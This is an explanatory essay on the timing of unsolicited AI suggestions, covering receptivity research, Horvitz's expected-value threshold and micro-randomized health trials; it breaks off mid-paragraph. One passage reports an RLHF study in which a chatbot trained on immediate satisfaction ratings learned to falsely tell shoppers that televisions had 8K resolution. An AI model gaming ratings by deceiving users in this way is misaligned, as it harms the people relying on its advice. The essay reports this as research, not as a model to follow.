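# When an AI Assistant's Suggestion Is Welcome: Timing and Receptivity

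## What timing and receptivity mean for an AI assistant

Besides answering requests, an AI assistant may volunteer a tip, a warning, the name of a service, or a next step. Even an accurate, kindly worded suggestion may not help if the person is busy, exhausted, or not ready to think about it. Engineers working on computer notifications took up this problem in the 1990s. Health researchers encountered it later when they began sending prompts to people's phones, and developers of assistants built on large language models face it now. Much of this work concerns receptivity, a person's ability and willingness to take in and use support at a given moment.

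Suppose a woman writes to a general-purpose chatbot at eleven in the evening. She says her father died that morning and asks for help wording an email to her employer. The assistant can write the email. It could also add a checklist for arranging a funeral, advice about sleeping after a shock, or the name of a grief counsellor. It could add any of these that night, when she next writes, in six weeks, or not at all.

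The checklist is a good suggestion, since she will probably need most of what is on it within days. Whether to offer it tonight depends on things like which tasks have deadlines and whether she can do anything about them at eleven at night. It also depends on how she would take it. Some people in her position would be relieved to have something to do, and others would close the window. Her message is weak evidence either way, because asking for an email suggests that she can still handle practical tasks, but it may equally mean that she wants to finish this one thing so that she can stop.

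### Being at risk, being free and being open

An unsolicited suggestion is advice, a resource or an action that the user did not ask for, whether the assistant offers it within a conversation or starts one to do so. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) defines proactivity similarly, as a system inferring what users need and offering suggestions without an explicit prompt. Some suggestions are hard to classify. A line in the email requesting bereavement leave is arguably part of what the woman asked for, but the counsellor's name is not.

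The terms "vulnerability" and "receptivity" come from research on just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs), which are health programmes, usually on a phone, that use changing information about a person to decide when and how to offer support. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2020) defines vulnerability as a state in which a person is at raised risk of a bad outcome, and receptivity as the state in which the person can receive, process and use the help. The paper's example is a prompt meant to get people out of their chairs. Someone who has been driving for hours is the kind of person the prompt is for, but she cannot act on it, and reading it at the wheel could cause a fatal crash.

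Interruptibility is narrower than receptivity. It is how little it would disrupt a person to have their attention drawn away now, and notification researchers usually judge it by whether people open what arrives. Opening a notification is weak evidence that its contents were useful. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (Mehrotra and Musolesi, 2017), a survey of this research, stresses that people's response also depends on what a message contains and who sent it. For example, users swipe away game invitations and marketing even when they have time to read them. Receptivity therefore always concerns a particular offer, whereas a moment can be good for interruption in general.

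Researchers do not always separate receptivity from interruptibility when they measure them. Mishra and colleagues counted a participant as receptive if she answered the app's opening greeting within ten minutes, before she had seen the advice. The measure is sensible for deciding when to send a greeting, but it is closer to interruptibility than to the full definition of receptivity, which includes using the support.

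A diary study shows most clearly what it is like when these states don't coincide. In *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System*, Bolpagni, Piffer and colleagues (2026) describe four weeks in which the five of them lived with a stress-management chatbot that their own group had built. For the first three weeks, it sent a prompt at 6:15 each weekday evening. One of them had just switched on a games console when a prompt arrived, and he wrote that the bot was "stealing the only space of peace" he had managed to find. He was free by any ordinary measure, but he was already recovering from stress in his own way, and the chatbot's offer of help interrupted that.

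In the opposite case, when someone was upset and unwilling to engage, they did not respond. One researcher missed every check-in on the day of a major crisis at work. Another left his diary blank for three days that he later remembered as the worst of the month. Bolpagni and colleagues conclude that more stress did not mean more openness to support. They suggest an inverted U, in which people with too little distress have nothing to be helped with and people with too much withdraw. Five specialists testing their own product cannot establish that shape, but *On the receptivity of employees to just in time self tracking* (Lentferink, Noordzij and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect of distress. Among 17 employees who used a stress app for two weeks, negative emotions seemed to make them less receptive to its messages, although they rated those messages as highly relevant.

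People in distress may still be receptive to some kinds of suggestion. The MINT diarists could tolerate a breathing exercise on bad days, whereas picturing their best possible self made one of them feel worse. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* reports a larger study that raises the same possibility. A fixed threshold of distress may have picked out moments that participants did not regard as chances to seek support, while a question about needing support may have tracked their readiness for it. The study suggests that a nudge to contact a friend might suit receptive moments and a breathing exercise might suit acute distress. That remains a hypothesis, but it is a reason to assess receptivity to each kind of suggestion separately.

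The bereaved woman is very likely vulnerable. She is also interruptible in the sense that applies to notifications, because she is holding her phone and reading the screen. Neither fact shows that she is receptive to being given a counsellor's name. An assistant that assumed she was receptive because she was present would be making the mistake that the ten-minute measure can lead to.

One way to find out whether a suggestion is welcome is to ask. In *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention*, a two-week study with older adults affected by cognitive decline, a chatbot first checked whether there was a need. It then asked whether the person felt able and willing to do the suggested activity later that day. It made the suggestion, for example a half-hour walk, only if the person said yes. Similarly, the assistant could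 ask at the end of the email whether a list of what has to happen this week would be useful, now or another time. That question is also unsolicited, and she has to read it and decide, but it takes less effort than the list.

### Replying and starting contact

Timing arises for an assistant in two settings, and the evidence from one does not transfer automatically to the other.

When a user starts a conversation, the assistant already has her attention, but it still has to decide what to say and in what order. With a grieving user, for example, it must decide whether to offer condolences before or after helping with an email, whether to ask a question before giving advice, and whether to give advice at all. The typical error is premature problem-solving, which means offering solutions before exploring the person's situation. A text-only assistant has to judge this from the user's words alone.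 It cannot see that she is crying, or that her sister is sitting beside her and is handling the funeral.

In the other setting, the assistant chooses whether to start contact. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* (Dowling, Rodda and Merkouris, 2023) uses the usual labels, "pull" for support that people initiate when they want it and "push" for support that a program initiates. A proactive assistant, an AI system that can speak or act without a prompt from the user, provides push support. Because it has no request to respond to, it needs other information, which may come from sensors, a calendar and a memory of earlier conversations.

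More data does not remove the difficulty. *ProAgent* (2025) tested an assistant that acts on what wearable devices pick up from the surroundings. Based on its user study, it recommends that the system look for cues that the person intends to do something, rather than offer help whenever a relevant object is present. By the same reasoning, a calendar entry reading "funeral, Thursday" shows that funeral advice is relevant, but not whether the user wants it. Body sensors can also be misleading. One of the MINT researchers was nearly hit by a car and found no trace of it in his skin-conductance data, and a colleague's watch regularly reported high stress when she felt calm.

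A system that starts contact has options between speaking and staying silent. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between preparing content, inviting attention, delivering a response and waiting. PANDALens, one of the systems it covers, shows a small prompt at the edge of the wearer's view and enables audio only if the wearer indicates interest. Notification researchers have also tried holding a message back until the user is free, up to a fixed limit. In one study that Mehrotra and Musolesi review, 113 office users went from busy to free in about two minutes, and low-urgency email could wait for four. Delays that short suit someone finishing a paragraph, but the woman is unlikely to be ready to discuss counselling four minutes later.

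The consequences of a mistake also differ. She can scroll past an unwanted paragraph under the email, though it may leave her feeling that the assistant missed the point. An unprompted message may reach her at the graveside. Dowling and colleagues built a "provide nothing" option into their gambling apps for moments when support would be unwelcome, inconvenient or unsafe, and they cite the argument that pressing help on an unreceptive person can do harm by wearing down her willingness to engage. But if she never writes again, an assistant could offer something at six weeks only by contacting her first.

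Some cases fall in between. If she comes back after six weeks for a recipe and the assistant remembers her father, any offer would come in a conversation she started but would be based on memory rather than on what she has just typed. In other cases, the assistant is present throughout a task and can speak without being addressed. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) observed 16 people working with such a system, called SpotMe. One participant felt "pressure" when it spoke while they were still forming a thought, and another wanted it to look further ahead. Yet 13 of the 16 rated its timing from 5 to 7, with a mean of 5.63. Participants judged each moment by where they were in their own reasoning, and the favourable average hid some moments that went badly.

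### What ratings of replies can miss

Developers shape how an assistant behaves partly by collecting judgements of its replies. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score predicting how much people would like it. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. Some variants skip the reward model and use the choices to adjust the assistant directly.

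Suppose a rater compares two replies to the woman's message. One contains the email and two lines of sympathy. The other adds the funeral checklist, the sleep advice and the counsellor. The rater is probably at work, in daylight, with both parents alive, and may well find the longer reply more thorough. A careful rater could still prefer the shorter one, particularly if instructed to watch for premature advice, so the method can reward restraint. But both replies are for tonight, so the comparison can't include offering the checklist on Thursday. If the best course was to write the email now and mention the checklist when she next wrote, a rating of one reply couldn't credit that choice, because it spans two conversations. The gap is wider for an assistant that starts contact, because when it rightly withholds a message, there is nothing to rate.

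It also matters when people judge the assistant's help. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that RLHF relies mostly on immediate assessments of isolated interactions, and they test the consequences in simulated advice tasks. In the main task, a shopper who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, consults a chatbot that can see the full product details. The shopper's real benefit is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that fails the requirement, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price paid. When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction climbed steadily while real benefit fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When evaluators saw a simulated outcome of the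 purchase before rating, satisfaction and real benefit rose together.

Liang and colleagues' explanation is that an immediate rating is a forecast of how things will turn out, and the reply being rated influences that forecast. Their evaluators in training were language models, and the resulting fault was lying about televisions, which is quite different from bad timing. But in both cases, an immediate rating can differ from the later result. An unsolicited suggestion could also be unwelcome at first and prove useful later. For example, a counsellor's name that irritates her at eleven might be something she is glad to have in the spring.

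Ratings from real users show a related gap. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave more favourable thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to conversations flagged as liable to weaken their own judgement or agency than to conversations in general. Favourable ratings were less common when the conversations contained markers of distorted judgements or actions, which often included signs of regret. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn mainly from feedback given before any regret set in.

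### Whether timing is neglected

Some researchers hold that the field has passed over timing. In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of always-on assistants, Tao An writes, "What remains unmodeled is the decision of when to act unprompted." On An's account, researchers who studied interruptions from 1999 to 2017 analysed the downsides of interrupting carefully but had no capable assistant to apply their analysis to. Researchers working on proactive agents since 2024 have capable assistants and keep rediscovering those downsides piecemeal. The two groups hardly cite each other. For health apps, *Just-in-Time Adaptive Mechanisms of Popular Mobile Apps for Individuals With Depression* found that most of the measurements it reviewed could have been used to detect vulnerability but not receptivity, which researchers seemed to have investigated less often.

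This is false if it means that nobody has thought about the matter. In a published design guideline, Microsoft tells developers to decide when to act or interrupt based on the user's current task and environment. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) treats when to offer help as one of two basic design questions and lists recent work on it, including timing policies and models of the downsides of unneeded help. To concentrate on what to offer, the paper uses a simple rule for its own system, which offers help when the user pauses typing or asks for it. A pause is a reasonable trigger for a stalled essay, but in the bereaved woman's conversation it might mean that she is stuck or that she has put the phone down to cry.

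An's survey also acknowledges that mobile health programmes already run experiments to learn when to send support, randomizing the timing and measuring a short-term result. So the more specific claim to test is that almost none of this knowledge concerns distressed people in open-ended conversations, and that the methods used to train assistants give them little reason to wait. Evidence could overturn either part. Trials might show that the timing of an offer matters less to distressed people than its content or source, in which case neglecting it would do little harm. Or language models might already hold back at the right points, having learned to do so from human conversation without being deliberately taught.

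## The cost-benefit rule for speaking up

Calling a suggestion premature requires a standard for when speaking is worthwhile. The most explicit standard comes from decision theory, which ranks actions by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this idea to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the system can take the next step.

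Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. Its classifier was trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or drafted the appointment without asking. In the course slides *AI as Design Material*, Bilge Mutlu calls these options "act, ask, wait" and reports that LookOut never became a product.

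### Deriving the threshold

Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: the system acts or does not, and the user wants the help or does not. The decision depends on two differences between those values. Let b be how much better off the user is with a welcome suggestion than with silence. Let c be how much worse off she is with an unwelcome suggestion than with silence. If the suggestion is welcome with probability p, the expected value of speaking, compared with silence, is

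pb − (1 − p)c

Speaking beats silence when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(b + c) > c, so the assistant should speak when

p > c/(b + c)

The assistant has written the bereaved woman's email and could add the funeral checklist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a welcome checklist is worth 10 to her and an unwelcome one does harm of 5. The threshold is then 5/15, or one third, so the assistant should offer the checklist even if she is somewhat more likely to dislike it than to want it. If the harm is instead 40, because she would feel hurried past her father's death, the threshold rises to 40/50, or 0.8. At even odds, the offer's expected value is 2.5 in the first case and −15 in the second.

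Two people could therefore agree about how likely she is to want the checklist but disagree about offering it, because they differ on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Horvitz expected such values to shift with context. The threshold rises when a user is concentrating hard on something else, because unwanted help does more harm, and falls when she is in a rush, because she loses more if the system fails to help.

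For many products c is tiny. Mutlu's example is the grey text that Gmail proposes as someone types, which takes almost no effort to ignore. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Interpretive Proactivity*, treat suggestions in general this way, since the user can ignore a wrong one and lose nothing. They contrast this with autocorrect, which puts wrong guesses straight into the text for the user to repair, and argue that the consequences of errors should drive its design. The same argument applies to a suggestion that hurts someone who has just been bereaved, because she has already read the checklist by the time she can ignore it.

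### Asking first and waiting

Suppose the assistant asks whether she would like a checklist, she answers truthfully, and the question itself does her harm k whatever she answers. She gets the checklist only if she wants it, so asking is worth pb − k. Asking is better than silence when p is above k/b, and better than speaking outright when p is below 1 − k/c. With k = 1, asking is the best option when p is between 0.1 and 0.8 if c is 5, and between 0.1 and 0.975 if c is 40.

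Asking is best when k, the burden of asking, is smaller than both pb, the expected benefit that silence gives up, and (1 − p)c, the expected harm that speaking risks. If k is greater than bc/(b + c), asking is never the best choice, whatever p is. With b = 10, that limit is about 3.3 when the harm is 5 and 8 when the harm is 40. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people use a similar rule, asking a clarifying question when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve with full information.

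Even asking may hurt her on such a night. Horvitz lets the value of asking depend on whether the user wants the service. If the question does her 1 unit of harm when she wants the checklist but 8 when any mention of a funeral is painful, asking beats silence only when p, the probability that she wants it, is above 8/17, or about 0.47. She might also say yes out of politeness and get a checklist she doesn't want, which asking was supposed to prevent. Research on advice between people is relevant to how people take requests for permission.

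One reason to wait is that her readiness may change. She may want the checklist on Thursday even though she would not have wanted it tonight. Wang and Kuang cite an experiment showing a similar change, in which people reviewing videos of usability tests strongly preferred to receive ChatGPT's suggestions after they had formed their own view.

The other reason to wait is that the assistant may learn more about her, and can then speak if the news is good and stay silent if it is bad. This helps even though the assistant can't expect learning more to raise its estimate on average, since a sound estimate already accounts for everything it might learn. Suppose p is 0.5 tonight and her next message will move it to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. With harm at 40, offering the checklist at 0.9 is worth 5, so waiting for that message and speaking only if p rises is worth 2.5 on average, compared with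 −15 for speaking now.

But the benefit may shrink as deadlines pass, and she may not come back. Let r be the chance that she writes again in time, and let p₂ and b₂ be the probability and benefit at that point. Waiting and then offering the checklist is worth r[p₂b₂ − (1 − p₂)c]. Waiting is better than both silence and speaking now when this value is above both zero, the value of silence, and pb − (1 − p)c, the value of speaking now. The table below assumes that p rises from 0.5 tonight to 0.9 next time, the benefit falls from 10 to 8, a question costs 1, and she is certain to return.

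| Choice | Value if harm is 5 | Value if harm is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Offer the checklist tonight | 2.5 | −15 |
| Ask tonight | 4 | 4 |
| Wait, then offer it | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Wait, then ask | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Waiting is better in both columns, although with the larger harm the assistant should still ask later. Asking tonight becomes better if the chance that she returns falls below about 60% in the first column or 65% in the second. A chatbot that only replies can do little to raise that chance.

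LookOut waited only seconds before offering help. Horvitz recorded how long users spent on a message before turning to the calendar, and found that the time rose with the message's length and then levelled off. LookOut could use this pattern to decide how long to wait. If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, but it stayed longer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help.

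### The rule in recent research

The survey by An is organized around the same rule: intervene if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. It sorts the literature into five layers: signals, decision, action, memory and evaluation. In the bereaved woman's case, these are roughly what the assistant can observe, whether it speaks, what it offers, what it retains from earlier conversations, and how to tell whether it chose well. An regards evaluation as the layer that holds back the others, because open-ended assistance has no agreed measure of a good outcome.

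An complains that researchers on interruption and researchers on proactive agents hardly cite each other. According to An, recent papers each weigh only one downside of interrupting, such as false alarms, cognitive load, breaches of social norms or computing time, and none considers them all together.

In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) derive a threshold of the same form as Horvitz's from general work on classification errors, without citing the 1999 paper. Their version also separates the probability that the user needs help from the probability that she would accept it, which p combines. In the notation used here, if the probability that she needs help is n, the probability that she would accept it must exceed c/(c + nb). With b = 10 and c = 5, the threshold is one third when the need is certain and 0.71 when n is 0.2.

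Other papers from 2026 do cite the older work. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) traces its question to Horvitz, and *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) lists earlier studies of interruption at different moments within a task. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend Horvitz's expected-utility comparison to agents built on language models. An's "almost without citing each other" therefore seems too strong for the most recent papers on timing. But these are also the papers most likely to cite such work, so they are weak evidence about research on proactive agents in general.

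### Finding the numbers

The derivation is hard to fault once b, c and p are given. Getting them for a grieving stranger is another matter.

LookOut came with default values. Users could change these or directly set the two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. A threshold implies a ratio between harm and benefit. Someone who chooses to hear only suggestions with at least a 0.8 chance of being welcome is treating an unwelcome one as four times as bad as a welcome one is good. Asking users to make that choice is reasonable when they are setting up a calendar tool. But the bereaved woman may have chosen her settings in the spring, when her father was well, and she is unlikely to revise them tonight. In practice the developer's default would decide, and a developer that profits from use has a motive to count engagement as benefit. Tang and colleagues guard against this by requiring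 long-term benefits to be ones the user endorses, and they warn against automatically maximizing acceptance or engagement. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each harm and benefit.

Distress may raise both the benefit of a suggestion and the harm it could do, but the threshold depends only on their ratio. If the benefit doubles from 10 to 20 and the harm from 5 to 10, the threshold stays at one third. If the harm rises to 40 while the benefit only doubles, the threshold becomes two thirds. The rule alone therefore doesn't justify offering more, or holding back, just because someone is suffering. Doubling both values does strengthen the case for asking first. If the burden of a question stays at 1, asking is best when the probability that the suggestion is welcome is between 0.05 and 0.9, instead of between 0.1 and 0.8. That advantage shrinks if distress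 also makes questions harder to bear.

Fu and colleagues assume fixed costs for missed help and false alarms, but acknowledge that the real costs change. They say missed help becomes more harmful near a deadline, and false alarms become less harmful once a user is visibly stuck. This is plausible for a programmer whose tests keep failing. But false alarms could easily be more harmful when a user is visibly grieving, so a rule tuned on office work may adjust the cost in the wrong direction when the user is in distress.

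The probability p also has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the suggestions an assistant rates at 0.8 should turn out to be welcome. Calibration was easier for LookOut because it predicted a single kind of action and could soon detect whether the user opened the calendar. An assistant talking with someone about a death has no comparable way to check whether its suggestion was welcome.

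An assistant with poor probability estimates may do worse by following the cost-benefit rule closely. Fu and colleagues tested decision rules on 233 clips of computer use and daily life, with language models judging whether help was needed and acceptable. With a model's uncalibrated probabilities, a threshold calculated from fixed costs caught only 39% of the moments that called for help, while a plain cut-off of one half caught 92%, with fewer false alarms. Thresholds that varied with the estimated need beat the plain cut-off only after the researchers trained the model to give better probabilities.

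In the invented example, with harm at 40, an assistant that estimates p at 0.85 expects to gain 2.5 by offering the checklist. If p is actually 0.7, the offer is worth −5. Asking first, which subtracts 1, would have been worth 6, compared with the 7.5 the assistant expected. A bad estimate changes the value of asking much less than the value of offering, which seems to me the best argument for asking when the only evidence is a few lines of text. Whether sensors improve the estimate is a question for the studies that try to predict receptive moments.

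### Repeated offers and the cost of silence

The calculation so far treats every offer as if it were the first. Suppose each offer that evening adds 3 to the harm the next one does if it is unwelcome. If every offer is equally likely to be welcome or unwelcome, with a benefit of 10 and an initial harm of 5, the first offer is worth 2.5, the second 1 and the third −0.5. An assistant that kept using the initial harm would make all three.

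Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the total attention an agent's questions demand from a user, using simulated customers in shopping and support tasks. They counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one unit if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, such as asking a customer to confirm the only order they had placed. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the attention demanded by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the task reward they had earned without a limit.

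Human annotators also compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and agreed with the cost measure 75% of the time about which took more effort. The measure therefore detects differences in effort that counting questions misses, though it doesn't cover hurt. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much reward a user would give up to save a unit of attention, because this varies between people and an agent doesn't know it in advance. For an assistant that can start contact, the natural equivalent would be a limit per week or month, and Tang and colleagues' framework includes cumulative budgets of this kind.

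Silence has a value of zero in the formula only because the other outcomes are measured against it. Horvitz gives it a lower value when the user wanted help, and b includes that loss. If the checklist would save the woman from missing an important deadline, b might be 60, and even with harm at 40 the threshold would fall to 0.4. Google Labs, writing about coding agents, describes silence as an explicit decision, since interrupting a developer who is concentrating does real harm, but like any decision it can be wrong.

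Such mistakes are hard to detect because users can't rate a suggestion they never saw. Tang and colleagues point out that, as a result, a system that learns from accepted suggestions will favour moments when people accept easily and may overlook other people who would have benefited.

### Consent and social role

Some would say that expected value is the wrong kind of reason for speaking. A neighbour might correctly judge that the bereaved woman would benefit from counselling and still have no right to suggest it, whereas her sister or her doctor could. On this view, what she has agreed to and who is speaking determine whether the suggestion is appropriate.

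Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an AI Act?*, give a related account that doesn't calculate value. They distinguish the observable scene from what it means to the person in it. A person will behave differently in the same living room depending on whether it is her own or someone else's. From this distinction they derive design principles, including holding back when the moment is wrong and letting users defer, reject or change what the system proposes. They have not tested the model, and its principles give little guidance when they conflict, such as when a person needs support but has given every sign of wanting to be left alone.

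One of the twelve principles in Horvitz's paper calls for behaviour that fits social expectations of a benevolent assistant, and Horvitz modelled LookOut on a "courteous butler" who notices when someone is too busy to reply. The formula, however, has no term for permission. One could add the lack of consent to c, but then a large enough benefit would outweigh it, which a defender of consent denies.

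Tang and colleagues answer this by making permission a constraint. Their system first removes any action that the user has not authorized or that is too likely to lead to severe harm. It then compares the expected values of the remaining actions. Permission changes only when the user verifiably gives, alters or withdraws it, so accepting one suggestion does not authorize the next. The assistant might therefore be free to mention a counsellor below the email but not to book an appointment, however beneficial the booking would be. The constraint on severe harm can also rule out silence, for example if the woman wrote that she was in immediate danger.

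Consent works well as a constraint because a user can give or refuse it. Social role is harder to define as one because people have not settled what a chatbot is to someone in grief. A remark that is presumptuous from a writing tool might be ordinary from a companion the person talks to every night. Tang and colleagues allow a system to ask for authorization it lacks, but asking is itself an interruption, so someone still has to judge whether it is the right time to ask.

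## Trials that randomize when a prompt is sent

Health researchers test prompts by randomly choosing whether to send one at many moments in each participant's day, then comparing what people do after a prompt with what they do without one. The average difference is like the expected value of speaking in Horvitz's rule, but only for the outcome that the researchers measured. A step count, for example, would reflect an extra walk that the prompt led someone to take, but not any annoyance it caused.

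### The parts of an adaptive programme

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains micro-randomized trials using HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. The app's developers wanted to build a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI), which has six parts.

A decision point is a moment when the app chooses whether to offer something, and what. HeartSteps had five a day. The team first planned one for every waking minute, but earlier data on employed people showed that step counts varied most around the two commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner. Participants chose the exact times. The intervention options are what the app can do at a decision point. HeartSteps could suggest a walk of two to five minutes, suggest a minute or two of movement to break up sitting, or do nothing.

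Tailoring variables are the facts about a person and her surroundings that the app uses to choose between these options, and a decision rule maps those facts to an option. One possible rule for HeartSteps is to suggest a walk if she is at home or at work and send nothing otherwise. The smoking programme described in *Missing data in microrandomized trials* has a decision point every two hours of the waking day and uses people's reported stress as its tailoring variable.

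The proximal outcome is the short-term result that a prompt is meant to change, and the distal outcome is the long-term goal. For the HeartSteps suggestions, the proximal outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, and the distal outcome was long-term physical activity. The team chose 30 minutes because it judged that 15 might not give people time to act and that an hour would include too much unrelated walking. The proximal outcome can improve without the distal one, for example if someone takes the suggested walk and then walks less in the evening.

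### How a micro-randomized trial works

A micro-randomized trial collects the evidence for choosing a decision rule. While it runs, chance takes the place of the rule. At each decision point in HeartSteps, the app went through four steps:

1. It checked whether the participant was available. She was unavailable if she seemed to be driving, was already walking or had just stopped, had switched suggestions off for a few hours, or had no internet connection.
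2. If she was available, it chose at random, with a probability of 0.3 for a walking suggestion, 0.3 for a suggestion to break up sitting, and 0.4 for nothing.
3. It delivered the result to her phone's lock screen, where a suggestion stayed for up to 30 minutes.
4. A wristband counted her steps over the same 30 minutes.

When a HeartSteps participant was unavailable, the app did not randomize and sent nothing. This protected drivers, but the trial produced no evidence about those moments. The phone could not distinguish drivers from bus passengers, so HeartSteps can't show whether suggestions would have helped the passengers.

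The probabilities also limit how often the app interrupts people. The HeartSteps team aimed for two suggestions a day, but in pilot tests people missed about one a day because their phones were in bags or coats, so the team set the probabilities to deliver three. BariFit, a programme for people who have had weight-loss surgery, sent activity suggestions with a total probability of 0.3 at each of five daily points, because its designers expected participants to tolerate about 1.5 a day.

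Repeated randomization lets researchers compare the same person's responses at different times, as well as compare different people, so a trial can be small. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (Seewald, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports the HeartSteps team's calculation that 32 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, if people were available 70% of the time.

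### The causal excursion effect

The quantity that these trials estimate is the causal excursion effect. It is the average difference in the next proximal outcome between sending and not sending at time t, among available moments in a given state:

β(t, s) = E[Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ = s]

- β(t, s) is the effect at decision point t for people in state s. In HeartSteps, t runs from 1 to 210, for five points a day over 42 days.
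- Āₜ₋₁ is the list of all the app's choices before t, each recorded as 1 for sending a suggestion or 0 for sending nothing.
- Yₜ₊₁ is the proximal outcome that follows. Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) is the step count if the app sends a suggestion at t, and Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) is the count if it does not, after the same earlier choices.
- Iₜ is 1 if the person is available at t and 0 if she is not.
- Sₜ is whatever feature of the moment the researchers want to examine, such as location, and s is one value of it, such as "at home or work".
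- E means the average, and the vertical bar means "given that".

Researchers can't observe a person's step count both with and without a suggestion at the same moment. But because the trial randomizes whether a suggestion is sent, available moments with a suggestion resemble those without one on average, so researchers can compare step counts between the two groups.

The invented table below covers two days for one person, with a coin flip at each available moment.

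| Decision point | Place | Available? | Suggestion | Steps in next 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elsewhere | No, driving | None | 20 |
| 2 | Work | Yes | Sent | 420 |
| 3 | Work | Yes | Not sent | 250 |
| 4 | Elsewhere | Yes | Sent | 500 |
| 5 | Home | Yes | Not sent | 210 |
| 6 | Elsewhere | Yes | Not sent | 540 |
| 7 | Elsewhere | Yes | Sent | 560 |
| 8 | Work | Yes | Sent | 320 |
| 9 | Elsewhere | No, already walking | None | 1,900 |
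| 10 | Elsewhere | Yes | Not sent | 500 |

At home or work, the average is 370 steps with a suggestion and 230 without, so the estimated effect is 140 steps. Elsewhere, the averages are 530 and 520, so the estimated effect is 10 steps. Across all eight available moments, the estimated effect is 75 steps.

The calculation has to exclude the two unavailable moments. If the researchers counted them as moments without a suggestion, the no-suggestion average elsewhere would rise from 520 to 740 steps, and suggestions would appear to reduce walking there by 210 steps. A real analysis pools thousands of moments from many people. It also adjusts for things that predict walking, such as steps in the previous half hour, to make the estimate more precise.

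An "excursion" is a single departure from the schedule that the trial has followed so far, so its effect depends on that schedule. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule of one prompt every other day with one of four a day. People on the busier schedule may have stopped paying attention, in which case one more prompt would do almost nothing, although the same prompt might work well on the lighter schedule. According to *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026), this dependence is useful to developers because the estimate indicates whether sending prompts more or less often in some context would improve on the trial's schedule. The estimate is less useful for a different product that sends prompts at a different rate.

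### HeartSteps and fading effects

Thirty-seven people completed HeartSteps, which gave 7,770 possible decision points. Averaged over the six weeks, a suggestion raised the 30-minute step count by about 14%, or roughly 35 steps above an average of 253. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a decrease of about 1% to an increase of 31%, so the average effect is probably positive but not firmly established. Seewald and colleagues report that walking suggestions had a statistically significant effect, while suggestions to break up sitting had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

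The effect also declined steeply during the trial, which the average obscures. Using a model in which the effect changes steadily from day to day, Qian and colleagues estimated that walking suggestions increased steps by 66% on the first day and 16% by the middle of the trial. The confidence interval for the daily change excludes zero, so the evidence for a decline is stronger than the evidence for the overall average effect. By day 29, the effect was no longer detectable.

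The obvious explanation is habituation, a fall in responsiveness after repeated exposure to the same kind of prompt. HeartSteps sent about three suggestions a day, and participants may have stopped noticing them. They may also have been keenest in the first week, however many prompts they received, or worn the wristband less as the weeks passed. Either would produce a similar curve. The main analysis counted missing steps as zero, so wearing the wristband less could add false zeros to moments with and without a suggestion, which would shrink the difference between them. Seewald and colleagues had a second step count from participants' phones to help check for such problems, but they warn that some gaps are impossible to explain.

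A better test of habituation compares moments soon after prompts with moments after a period without prompts, at the same stage of the programme. Micro-randomization makes this possible because it also randomizes how many prompts each person has recently received.

### Drink Less

Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023), in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, ran this kind of comparison with Drink Less, an app for people in the United Kingdom who drink at risky levels. The trial followed 349 users for the first 30 days after download. At 8 p.m. each day, the app randomly sent each user the standard message asking them to complete their drinks and mood diary (30% probability), a message from a bank of 30 new ones (30%), or nothing (40%). Each person had one decision point per day, for a total of 10,470. The proximal outcome was whether the user opened the app by 9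 p.m.

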